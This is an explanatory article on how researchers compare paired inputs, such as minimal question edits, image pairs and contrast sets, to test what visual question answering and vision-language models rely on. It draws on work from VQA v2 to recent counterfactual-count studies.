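# Comparing paired inputs to understand how visual question answering models behave

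## Visual question answering and the logic of comparing two inputs

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. Given a photograph of a street and the question "How many bikes are there?", a VQA model should return a number. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu et al., 2015) set out the task in the form that most later work follows and introduced a dataset of roughly 250,000 images and 760,000 questions, with ten people's answers to each question. Nearly nine in ten of those answers are a single word, which makes scoring easy. A model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it.

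An accuracy score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It does not show which words of the question or which parts of the image the model relied on. One of the simplest ways to find out is paired comparison, in which researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one known respect and compare the results. If changing a single word of the question changes the answer, the word mattered, but it is harder to work out what else the change implies.

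### Two generations of model

The published evidence comes from two kinds of system. From about 2015 to 2021, most VQA models were classifiers, which picked an answer from a fixed list. In the best model that Agrawal and colleagues built, one network turned the image into a vector (a list of numbers) and a second did the same for the question. The model multiplied the two vectors element by element, and a final stage gave a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the dataset, which covered 82.67% of the answers that people had given. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the winner of the 2017 VQA Challenge, which followed the same plan with a list of 3,129 answers. The list included every correct answer that occurred more than eight times in the training data, but about 7% of the training questions had no correct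 answer on it.

A fixed list of answers makes paired comparison convenient because the model scores the same candidates on both runs. A researcher can see "blue" gain probability even when "red" remains the top answer. However, the model may give a wrong answer only because the right one is missing from the list.

Today's systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. *MS-Resampler* (2026) describes the usual pipeline: a vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of vectors, a projector converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Qwen-VL and InternVL keep a separate encoder, while Chameleon and Emu3 instead place codes for the image in the same stream as the words, according to *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026). Because a VLM can write any text, comparing two of its outputs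 takes more care. Researchers extract the answer from the model's sentence, give it a set of options, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the next word. The language model inside a VLM has usually learned from a great deal of text before any training on images, so it can often produce a plausible answer without using the image.

### Why a right answer is weak evidence

One of the examples in *VQA* is "What color is the banana?". "Yellow" is a good answer even for someone who hasn't seen the picture. Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on the questions without the images, and it scored 50.39%, compared with 29.66% for answering "yes" to every question. Adding the images raised the model's score to 57.75%. On a parallel split of the data, people who saw only the question scored 40.81%, and people who also saw the image scored 83.30%. Without images, the model did better than people,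 presumably because it had learned patterns in the dataset as well as facts about bananas.

A model's prior is the answer it favours from the question's wording or from general knowledge, before it uses the details of the image. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, distinguish the *grounded answer*, which the image supports, from the *prior answer*, which a learned regularity favours. An example is prior-consistent when the two agree and prior-conflicting when they differ. An ordinary photograph of a peacock is prior-consistent when the question is how many legs the bird has. A model can reach "two" by counting the legs, or by recognising a peacock and recalling how many legs peacocks have. Telling these methods apart requires a prior-conflicting image, such as one of a three-legged peacock, for which counting gives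 "three" and recall gives "two".

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) measured the counting failures that accuracy on ordinary images can hide. They tested 16 VLMs on 554 pairs of images, each with an ordinary picture and an edited one that shows an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the edited images were not hard to read. In 77% of their errors on edited images, the models gave the familiar count. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, well below the 64.6% of Gemma-4-31B, an open model. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question barely changed accuracy, so recognising the parrot in the picture was evidently enough to make the models favour the familiar count.

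Estimates of how well a model can answer from priors alone depend heavily on the questions. The models in *HumanVQA* (2026) scored 57–94% on 960 items with the image and 49–60% without it, but the items came with answer options, so part of the score without the image comes from lucky guesses. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six of the smaller open VLMs on questions from existing benchmarks. These models scored 40–69% with the image and only 5–9% without it. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that models can answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks with no image. In some of its examples, the wording gives the answer away. For instance, "What is unusual about the color of the rose in this image?" suggests that the rose is not red.

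### One image, two questions

Take an invented example: an image of a red cup on a blue plate. Call the image I, and let Q be "What colour is the cup?" and Q′ be "What colour is the plate?". Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, an early attempt to find the words and image regions that support an answer, wrote a VQA model as a function of an image and a question. In that notation the comparison is

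f(I, Q) against f(I, Q′),

and the correct answers are "red" and "blue". The questions differ in one word and are otherwise the same, which makes them a minimal pair. The image is identical on both runs, so a difference in the output cannot come from the lighting, the resolution or the angle of the shot. Singla and colleagues rely on the same argument when they write several questions for each of 540 images. It does assume that a model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Many VLMs choose their words partly at random, and researchers have to switch the randomness off or repeat the runs.

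The prior, however, can change with the question. A model could answer "What colour is the banana?" and "What colour is the grass?" correctly from general knowledge, so its answer would change with the word even if it ignored the image. The example of cups and plates mostly avoids this problem because both come in all colours. Pairing two images with one question addresses it more directly. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the question and its prior are the same on both sides, so they cancel in the comparison.

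Suppose the model answers "red" and then "blue". Both answers are right, and the answer changed with the edited word. This is better evidence than two right answers to unrelated questions. A model that detects the two colours and picks between them at random gets, on average, half the questions right but only a quarter of the pairs. A model that always answers "red" also gets half the questions right, but none of the pairs. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its share of fully correct pairs can be anywhere from 2p − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to p. At 90% accuracy, that range is 80% to 90%. At 60%, it is 20% to 60%, so the pair score adds a good deal to what accuracy shows.

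If the model answers "red" both times, the edited word made no difference to the answer. The model may report the colour of the most conspicuous object regardless of the question, or it may have a prior for red. It may also have processed the word "plate" properly but misjudged the plate's colour. One pair is not enough to distinguish these explanations. A second image with the colours exchanged would help, because a prior for red would again give "red" twice, while a habit of reporting the cup's colour would give "blue" twice.

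The answer may also change to something wrong, from "red" to "white" or "green". The word then had an effect, and the specific error may indicate why the model failed. "White" suggests that the model relied on a prior about plates. If a green napkin lies beside the plate, "green" suggests that the model took the colour from the napkin. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to groups of similar objects, with questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?". An answer that matches the colour of a different car suggests that the model confused the objects rather than misperceived the colour.

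When both answers are wrong, the specific errors can help explain why. Answering "blue" and then "red" suggests that the model detected both colours and responded to the edited word, but attached each colour to the wrong object. Answering "green" both times, when nothing in the image is green, points to an earlier failure, and the pair is then almost no use for studying the effect of the edited word.

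### Edits that should and should not change the answer

Replacing "cup" with "plate" is an answer-changing edit, because the correct answer is different afterwards. An answer-preserving edit leaves the correct answer as it was: "What is the colour of the cup?" still calls for "red". Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, call the two kinds semantic changes and reformulations. For a picture of two animals, their "Which animal has longer fur?" turns into "Which animal has shorter fur?" or into "State which animal has longer fur." They also give a consistency score for each kind. With M(p) for the model's response to a prompt p, a pair scores 1 under these conditions and 0 otherwise:

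- for a reformulation, M(p₁) = M(p₂)
- for a semantic change, M(p₁) ≠ M(p₂)

Neither condition requires a correct answer. A model that called the cup blue and the plate red would still count as consistent on that pair. A stricter version of consistency gives credit only when both answers are right.

The looser version is useful in practice because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which proposed a way to test language-processing models, borrowed the idea from software engineering. Its invariance tests make a change that should leave the output the same, and its directional expectation tests make a change that should move the output in a certain way. Both check a relation between two outputs, so they work on unlabelled data.

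A study needs both answer-preserving and answer-changing edits because each misses one kind of failure. A model that ignores the object named in the question will pass any number of answer-preserving tests, because its answer never changes, so answer-changing edits are needed to catch it. Answer-preserving edits catch the opposite failure, in which a model reacts to every change of wording and so does well on a test that only checks whether the answer changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes excessive invariance, where a classifier ignores something relevant, and excessive sensitivity, where it reacts to something irrelevant, as complementary failures.

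For the cup image, a useful answer-preserving edit is "What colour is the cup on the plate?". The correct answer is still "red", although the question now contains the word "plate". If a model got the original pair right but answers "blue" here, it has probably been reacting to the word "plate" wherever it appears in the question, which the original pair could not have shown.

Answer-changing edits have received more attention. They are the basis of the second version of the VQA dataset, which matches each question with two images that have different answers, and of contrast sets, which add small variants of a test item. They were the harder kind for the 22 mostly older VLMs that Schmalfuss and colleagues tested. Such an edit can change the odds of a lucky guess, so comparing accuracy before and after it needs care. If the image shows a red pen and the options are a pen, a notebook and a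 cup, "Which object is red?" has one right option and "Which object is not red?" has two. On one benchmark, the models appeared more accurate on negated questions than on the originals, but correcting for chance reversed the order.

### Sensitivity, use and reasoning

Researchers who see an answer change may be tempted to make three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the answer is *sensitive* to some element of the input, meaning that altering the element changes the output. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested this by blurring the part of the image that a question asks about and measuring how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, the probabilities hardly changed on 40% to 97% of samples, depending on the model and the benchmark. Some of that stability may be harmless, since a red cup is still red after blurring.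 An unchanged answer shows that a model ignored evidence only if the edit removed it.

A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the element as evidence, so that its answer changes in the way the element's content calls for. Ding and colleagues found that a model can depend on an image while seldom using it this way. They tested images that contradict a familiar count, such as a pig with the wrong number of legs. Replacing these images with plain grey changed 94.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, which makes the model look heavily dependent on the image. The researchers also had the model draw a box around each leg, or whatever the question asked it to count, in the edited and original images. Among the pairs where the number of boxes differed, the answer differed in only 10.9%, including changes to a wrong answer. The model gave the familiar count for 16.6% of the edited items without an image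 and 75.9% with one. Apparently the picture of the animal triggered the model's prior expectation about the count.

A model can also contain the right information and still answer wrongly. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, took 138 images for which the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B had counted correctly and replaced them with edited versions that had a different count. The model kept its old answer in 131 cases. Yet a small classifier could recover the true count from the model's intermediate layers in about half of the cases where the model wrongly gave the familiar one.

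The strongest claim is that the model *reasons* from the element in the intended way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the standard warning about this claim, using a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In its training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network relied on position, so it did well on test images with the same layout and failed when the positions changed. Similarly, a model asked about the cup and the plate could learn to match "cup" with the upper patch of colour in a picture of crockery and "plate" with the lower one. It would answer "red" and "blue", respond to the edited word, and take both colours from the image without identifying a cup. A picture with the plate on a shelf above the cup would expose this rule, but not other rules of the same sort.

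## How paired comparison developed, from sentence pairs to contrast sets

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described the reasoning behind paired comparison in *A System of Logic* (1843), where he called it the method of difference. According to Mill, if something happens in one case but not in another, and the two cases are alike in every circumstance except one, then that circumstance is the effect, the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause. A controlled experiment deliberately creates two cases that differ in one circumstance, and so does asking a model about the cup and then about the plate.

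The word "cup" is only part of the cause of the answer "red", which also depends on the image, the rest of the question and what the model learned in training. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton asked what singles out one cause as the explanation. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton's Difference Condition, from 1990 and quoted in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), covers questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?". Under this rule, a good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. If someone asks why a barn burned down today rather than yesterday, oxygen doesn't explain it, because it was there on both days.

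The right explanation therefore depends on Q. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", with the answer "the drawer". The answer is not "on the bed" because the pillow case is not in use, and it is not "in the laundry hamper" because the pillow case is clean. A different part of the question rules out each alternative. Similarly, in a VQA pair, editing "cup" to "plate" helps explain why a model answered "red" rather than "blue", but not why it answered "red" rather than "pink".

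The program MICE starts from the alternative answer and searches for a small edit that makes a language model switch to it. It found such an edit for at least 91.5% of the items on each of three tasks. But the edits changed 17% to 33% of the words on average, far from the one-word changes that make a pair easy to interpret.

The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics, where it means two words that differ in one sound and have different meanings, such as "pat" and "bat". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1946 work by the linguist Kenneth Pike for the term. "Pat" and "bat" show that the difference between p and b can distinguish English words. English speakers also pronounce the p in "pin" with a puff of air that is missing from "spin", but no two English words differ only in that puff. An answer-changing edit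 applies the same test to questions, except that the edit changes the correct answer instead of a word's meaning.

### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed in 2010 to test machines with pairs of sentences. He named them Winograd schemas after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, offered the test as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Their best-known schema begins with this sentence:

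"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."

A contestant has to decide what "it" refers to, and here the answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase instead. A program that always chooses the first object mentioned, or always the one nearest the pronoun, will give the same answer both times and get one sentence right and one wrong. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the same is true of every rule that ignores the changed word, because a clue elsewhere in the sentence favors the same object in both versions. Contestants saw one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a rule would score 50% on average. To do better, a program has to connect "big" and "small" with the objects, for example by knowing that things don't fit when they are too big or their container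 is too small.

In this design, the changed word may itself give the answer away. Levesque and colleagues rejected a schema in which women stop taking pills because "they" were either pregnant or carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can answer without using the rest of the sentence. They also rejected a schema about a racecar passing a school bus, because "racecar" and "fast" so often occur together, and suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. The VQA pair about the banana and the grass has the same flaw.

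Such associations are hard to rule out, partly because their strength depends on which texts are used to measure it. Good schemas also took time to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the first collection, managed about three an hour.

No system did much better than chance in the 2016 competition. By November 2019, one had scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's originators, concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for a test of commonsense reasoning. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that people would find brute-force techniques for the challenge without solving the problem of understanding.

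Part of the trouble was scoring each sentence separately. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. Their rule gives any group of similar items the score of its worst member. For a language model trained on a large collection of similar sentences, this rule lowered the score on Winograd pairs from 89.71% to 79.41%.

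This is the lowest pair score possible at 89.71% accuracy: 2 × 89.71 − 100, or about 79.4%. The model must therefore have got exactly one sentence right in every pair it failed. Since there are only two candidates, it must have chosen the same object for both sentences, so changing the key word made no difference to its answer in about a fifth of the pairs.

The pair score still doesn't remove clues in the changed word. Elazar and colleagues deleted both candidates from the text, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The model then got 40.35% of the pairs right, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

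### Choosing between two captions

*Focused Evaluation for Image Description with Binary Forced-Choice Tasks* (Hodosh and Hockenmaier, 2016) applied a similar idea to images. It gave models a photograph with a true and a false caption and checked which caption scored higher. In one task, the false caption swapped two people, so that a man kissing a crying boy became a crying boy kissing a man. Both captions contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order can only guess.

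On 296 of these swaps, a model that writes captions chose correctly 69.3% of the time, while two models that match images with captions scored 52%. A third kind of model, which received no image and used only how often one word follows another in captions, scored 69.8%, so the captioning model's lead over the matching models may not come from better use of the image. Captions mention men carrying children more often than children carrying men, so the false caption tended to sound odd.

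A Winograd schema's design would have revealed this, because each sentence in a schema is correct in its own right, whereas the swapped caption was always false. Adding a second photograph, with the boy kissing the man, would have made the swapped caption correct for one of the two. The model without images would have chosen the same caption for both photographs and got one wrong. Taking false captions from other real photographs also helped. When the two captions shared only a type of scene, the word-sequence model fell to 48%, while the matching models scored 88–90%.

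Later researchers dealt with the problem in both ways. In *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2022) call the altered caption a foil. They had language models propose replacement words for some of the foils to make them sound about as natural as the true captions. They also kept word frequencies similar between captions and foils and checked how well text-only models performed.

*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) uses two images as well as two captions. In one example, a man feeds an elephant over a fence in one image and a giraffe in the other. A model must choose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption, with the options shown in both orders, which makes eight comparisons. Qwen 3 VL 8B, a fairly small open model, got all eight right for 72.3% of the 953 examples in English. Independent random guesses would all be right about 0.4%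 of the time.

### Clipart scenes with opposite answers

In VQA, a researcher can keep the question and edit the image until the answer changes. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, did this with yes/no questions about clipart scenes, which are easy to edit. They started with the clipart part of the original VQA dataset, where answering "yes" to everything scored 68.67% and a network that received only the questions scored 78.90%.

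Online workers were asked to change each scene so that the answer to its question flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers were told to make the smallest change that would work, trying new expressions and poses first, then moving objects, and adding or removing things only as a last resort. The question also had to make sense for the new scene. If it asked whether a woman is sitting on a couch, a worker could make her stand up but couldn't delete her.

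This didn't always work. The clipart library had no rain, so nobody could change the answer to "Is it raining?" from "no" to "yes". About 6% of the scenes in the balanced test set had no partner for reasons like this. Another 15% or so had none because the majority of ten people didn't give the answer the worker intended.

Zhang and colleagues then scored models on the remaining pairs, counting a pair only when both answers were right. A model that never receives the scene must give the same answer twice, so it scores zero. Two models that did receive the scene scored 78.49% and 79.20% on the original test, but 3.20% and 9.84% on the pairs. They had evidently learned to answer most questions without using the details that distinguish the paired scenes.

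After training on the balanced scenes, the same two designs got 23.13% and 34.73% of the pairs right. This is a large improvement, but tossing a coin for each scene would get 25%. Much of the difficulty is not visible in the usual accuracy measure. The better model scored 74.65% on the whole balanced test, while the network without images scored 63.33%, because VQA scoring gives partial credit when people disagree about an answer.

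### VQA v2

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to photographs and to questions of every kind. In the original VQA dataset, the answer could often be guessed from the question alone. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question scored 87%. "Yes" was so often correct because the question writers could see the photographs, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one.

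Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the dataset is not enough to fix this. Suppose a dataset asks "Is there a clock?" about 100 photographs, where the answer is always "yes", and "Is the man standing?" about 100 others, where the answer is always "no". The overall distribution of answers, P(A), is even, but the distribution for a given question, P(A | Q), is completely one-sided, so a model can get everything right from the question alone. The real dataset had a similar pattern. The answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing".

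Balancing each question separately removes this shortcut. If "Is there a clock?" comes with one photograph that has a clock and a similar one that doesn't, P(yes | Q) is one half, so the wording no longer helps predict the answer. This also works for questions with many possible answers, because the two images have different answers and a model that sees only the question can be right for at most one of them.

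Photographs were much harder to edit than clipart, so the researchers had workers find a second photograph instead. The process started from an image I, a question Q and its answer A:

1. A program chose the 24 images most similar to I, by comparing the vectors that an image-recognition network produced for them.
2. A worker picked one of the 24, I′, for which Q made sense but A was wrong. "What is the woman doing?" required an image with a woman in it.
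3. Ten other people answered Q for I′, and their most common answer became A′.

Workers chose "not possible" for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object the question asked about was too small to influence which images the program found, so none of the 24 contained it. Other times the answer the worker needed was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. Photographs that contradict a strong prior are scarce, so the method tended to fail on the questions where a second image would have been most useful.

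For about 9% of the questions, A′ was the same as A because people disagreed or the worker had made a mistake, so the dataset is only partly balanced. Even so, the spread of answers within each type of question, measured by entropy, rose by 56%. The new dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of image and question, almost twice as many as the original.

Goyal and colleagues tested three existing models on the balanced data, including MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA Challenge. They also retrained each model on the balanced data, once on a portion about as large as the original training set and once on all of it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

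| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training (same size), balanced test | Balanced training (full), balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |
| Hierarchical Co-attention | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| Deeper LSTM with image | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
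| Always the most common answer | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |

MCB lost about six points on the balanced test, falling from 60.36 to 54.22. Most of the loss came from yes/no questions, where it fell from 81.20 to 70.40. The question-only model lost nearly seven points overall, so MCB's lead over it hardly changed. The balanced test seems to have removed points that MCB had gained from the wording of the questions, while leaving its benefit from the image about the same.

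Training on the full balanced set brought MCB back to 59.14. Only 1.86 points of this recovery came from balancing with the same amount of training data, and the other 3.06 came from roughly doubling the data. But MCB's lead over the question-only model grew from about 13 points to 16, which suggests that it was getting more information from the image.

The scores on pairs are less encouraging. After training on the original data, Hierarchical Co-attention, a model that gives more weight to some image regions and words than to others, got both answers right for only 13.5% of the pairs. In 59.9% of them, it failed to distinguish the two images and gave the same answer to both. Balanced training raised the first figure to 17.7% and lowered the second to 49.4%, but when the model's two answers differed, at least one was still usually wrong. The researchers also used the pairs to train a model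 that explains its answers by showing a similar image with a different answer.

### From edited texts to contrast sets

VQA v2 used pairs for training as well as testing. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) did the same with text. The researchers asked online workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and positive ones as negative, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The film's genre usually stayed the same, so a classifier that had learned to associate certain genres with good reviews would be wrong about one review in each pair.

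A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other originals but 55.7% on the rewritten reviews. When trained only on the rewritten reviews, it scored 89.1% on reviews of that kind and 62.5% on the originals, so the rewritten reviews were no freer of misleading patterns. When trained on both, it scored 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the rewritten reviews, presumably because a misleading pattern that predicts the answer for one review in a pair fails for the other.

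Kaushik and colleagues also tested the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A network trained only on the second sentence of each original example, much like a question-only model in VQA, got 69% right. A network trained the same way on the combined data did hardly better than guessing.

Gardner and colleagues used small edits only for testing, and extended the pair to a set. A contrast set is a test item together with slightly changed versions of it, which usually have a different correct answer. To explain its purpose, the researchers pictured the items of a task as points on a plane, where a winding line separates those with one correct answer from those with another. People who collect data tend to repeat themselves, which leaves parts of the plane empty, and a straight line may be enough to separate the points they collect. New test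 items from the same source leave the same parts empty, so a model that has learned the straight line will do well on them too. It will fail on items that lie close to an existing one but on the other side of the winding line.

They call the correct answers in the neighbourhood of an item x its *local decision boundary*. Formally, this is the set

{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε},

where x′ is a possible input, y′ is its correct answer, d measures the distance between two inputs and ε is a small number. Their formal definition of a contrast set is any sample from this set. Nobody has a good general measure of distance between two sentences or two photographs, so in practice experts judge which changes are small. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets every item right, including the original.

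The researchers wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. One is NLVR2, in which a model receives two photographs and a sentence and must classify the sentence as true or false. One original sentence describes two chow dogs of similar colour and posture face to face in one image. The variants change the dogs to cats, increase their number to three, or give them different colours, and each edit makes the sentence false. Another variant keeps the sentence but replaces a photograph.

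LXMERT, a strong model at the time, scored 76.4% on the original NLVR2 test and 61.1% on the 994 variants. It was consistent on 30.1% of the 479 sets. Each set has about three items, counting the original, so a model with LXMERT's accuracy would be consistent on about 27% of them if its errors were unrelated. The 15-point drop on the variants is therefore more informative than the consistency figure.

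Some of the drop could come from harder items. To check this, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, which did not include NLVR2. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, much less than the models' scores fell on most of the ten datasets.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" advises against consulting a model while writing the variants, since the test would then reflect that model's weaknesses. It also keeps the contrast sets out of the training data, because a model could learn their writers' habits. A model that fails on the variants has the wrong decision boundary near the original item, but passing doesn't confirm that the boundary is right, since no one can write every possible variant.

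For most of the datasets, writing a variant took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues doubted that programs could write the variants instead, because a program that changes the correct answer usually has to work out the new one. Researchers later automated the process for GQA, a VQA dataset whose images come with structured descriptions that supply the new answers.

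## Changing one word of the question so that the answer should change

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) replaced words in the questions they put to a VQA classifier that scored 61.1% on the original VQA dataset, when the best model scored 66.7%. The classifier correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". It also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were, and when asked "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building", so its correct answer evidently didn't depend on the word "symmetrical".

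### Choosing the words to replace

The researchers did not find these questions by trial and error. They first gave every word a score with integrated gradients, an attribution method that two of them had helped to develop. For each number x_i in the input, the method computes

IG_i(x, x′) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα.

A network receives each word as a list of numbers. Here x holds the numbers for the whole question, x′ holds those for an empty question, and F is the probability that the network gives to its answer. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the empty question to the real one, while the image stays the same. At each point, the derivative measures how much a slight change in x_i, one of the numbers in x, would alter the probability. The integral averages these derivatives, and multiplying by x_i − x′_i gives that number's share of the total change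 in probability. A word's score is the sum of the shares of its numbers.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the probability of "very" is 0.1 for the empty question and 0.9 for the full one, the method divides 0.8 among the words, and a word with no influence gets a score of zero. Integrated gradients is therefore also a paired comparison, between the full question and an empty one. When the network gives the same answer to both, there is little to explain, and Mudrakarta and colleagues left those cases out.

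The intermediate inputs are blends of words and blanks that nobody would type, so the scores may not describe how the network handles real questions. Editing the questions is a way to check. In the question about the bricks, "how" and "bricks" had high scores and most other words had low ones. Replacing low-scoring words left the answer unchanged. Across the dataset, words like "what", "how" and "there" often scored highest, while nouns often scored low.

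In a word-dropping test, Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except those that most often had the top score. When they kept only "color", the network answered about 31% of questions correctly, more than half its original accuracy. It still got about 27% right when every question was empty, so keeping "color" added only about four percentage points. They concluded that the network relied largely on the image. But answering "yes" to every question does about as well on this dataset, so the network could have reached 27% by giving a few common answers without using the image.

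They also replaced the subject of each question with a low-scoring noun, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". The network gave the same answer as before to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The subject evidently had little effect on most answers, but this doesn't make the repeated answers wrong. A question about the colour of a childhood has no correct answer, and the network couldn't indicate that because it had to choose from a list of 3,000 answers.

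In a third test, the edits should not have changed the answer, but the network often changed it anyway. The researchers built short phrases from high-scoring words and put them in front of the questions. "In not a lot of words" lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%, "in not many words" lowered it to 32.5%, and "what is the answer to" lowered it to 31.7%. The network withstood all three on only 19% of questions. Phrases without high-scoring words, such as "tell me" and "answer this for me", did less damage: accuracy across three of them together was 46.9%. The scores therefore predicted which words would matter, although any unfamiliar opening did some harm.

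An example in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) suggests how these phrases change a model's answer. A model answered "yellow" when asked for the colour of a fruit. When "in not many words" was added to the front of the question, it answered "1", presumably because "many" usually appears in counting questions.

Halbe also tested models trained on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. Many of its questions have no answer, so these models can reply "unanswerable". They usually did so when Halbe substituted low-scoring words that changed a question's meaning. That seems better than repeating the old answer, but one of the models, Pythia, may simply treat anything unfamiliar as unanswerable. It gave that reply to 58% of unedited questions, and to 97% when the questions began with two of the harmless phrases.

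### Taking the new answer from a scene graph

A replacement that makes sense, and has a known answer, avoids this difficulty. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, wrote a program that produces such replacements for GQA. Each GQA image comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects in the image, their attributes (a fence may be "wood") and the relations between them (a puddle may be "near" the fence). One image shows a zebra, a puddle and a fence, and the answer to "Is there a fence near the puddle?" is "yes". The program edits the question as follows:

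1. It matches the question to the template "Is there X near the Y?", which makes X the fence and Y the puddle.
2. It finds the puddle in the scene graph, allowing for synonyms and plurals.
3. It picks a different object, such as a wall, and checks that the scene graph doesn't contain one.
4. It writes "Is there a wall near the puddle?", corrects the grammar if necessary, and checks that GQA doesn't already include the question. The new answer is "no".

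If no replacement passes the checks, the program leaves the question unchanged. It can also edit a relation, such as changing "left" to "right" in "Is the puddle to the left of the zebra?", which changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

The scene graph contains no wall, so a model can answer both questions just by checking which objects are present, without working out what is near the puddle. That check isn't enough when "left" is changed to "right", because both questions mention the same two objects.

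Bitton and colleagues used six templates that covered about 29,000 questions, or 22% of GQA's validation set. They tested MAC and LXMERT, the two best GQA models with public code at the time. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original questions and on up to five variants of each. The last template has two versions, one that replaces an object and one that replaces the relation.

| What the template asks | LXMERT, original | LXMERT, edited | MAC, original | MAC, edited |
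|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side an object is on | 94 | 81 | 68 | 57 |
| What colour an object is | 69 | 62 | 49 | 49 |
| Whether one object is near another | 98 | 79 | 85 | 66 |
| Whether either of two objects is visible | 95 | 65 | 88 | 53 |
| Whether one object is to the left (right, etc.) of another | 96 and 93 | 69 and 55 | 85 and 71 | 44 and 38 |
| All | 83.9 | 67.2 | 64.9 | 51.5 |

MAC's scores of 44% and 38% are for yes/no questions, where random guessing would get 50%. A model can score below 50% by giving the same answer to the original question and its variant. The edit changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no" or the reverse, so a model that answers the original correctly and repeats that answer gets the variant wrong.

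The researchers had people answer 553 of the original questions and a variant of each to check whether the variants were harder or contained mistakes. People's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 72.3%, and errors in the scene graphs, such as a visible object missing from the graph, explained 3.5 points of the drop. If those errors lowered the models' accuracy by about as much, roughly 10 to 13 points of the models' drop must have other causes. LXMERT was about seven points more accurate than people on the original questions but less accurate than people on the variants. It had probably learned how GQA resolves ambiguous questions, which helped less once the questions changed.

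### When errors come in pairs

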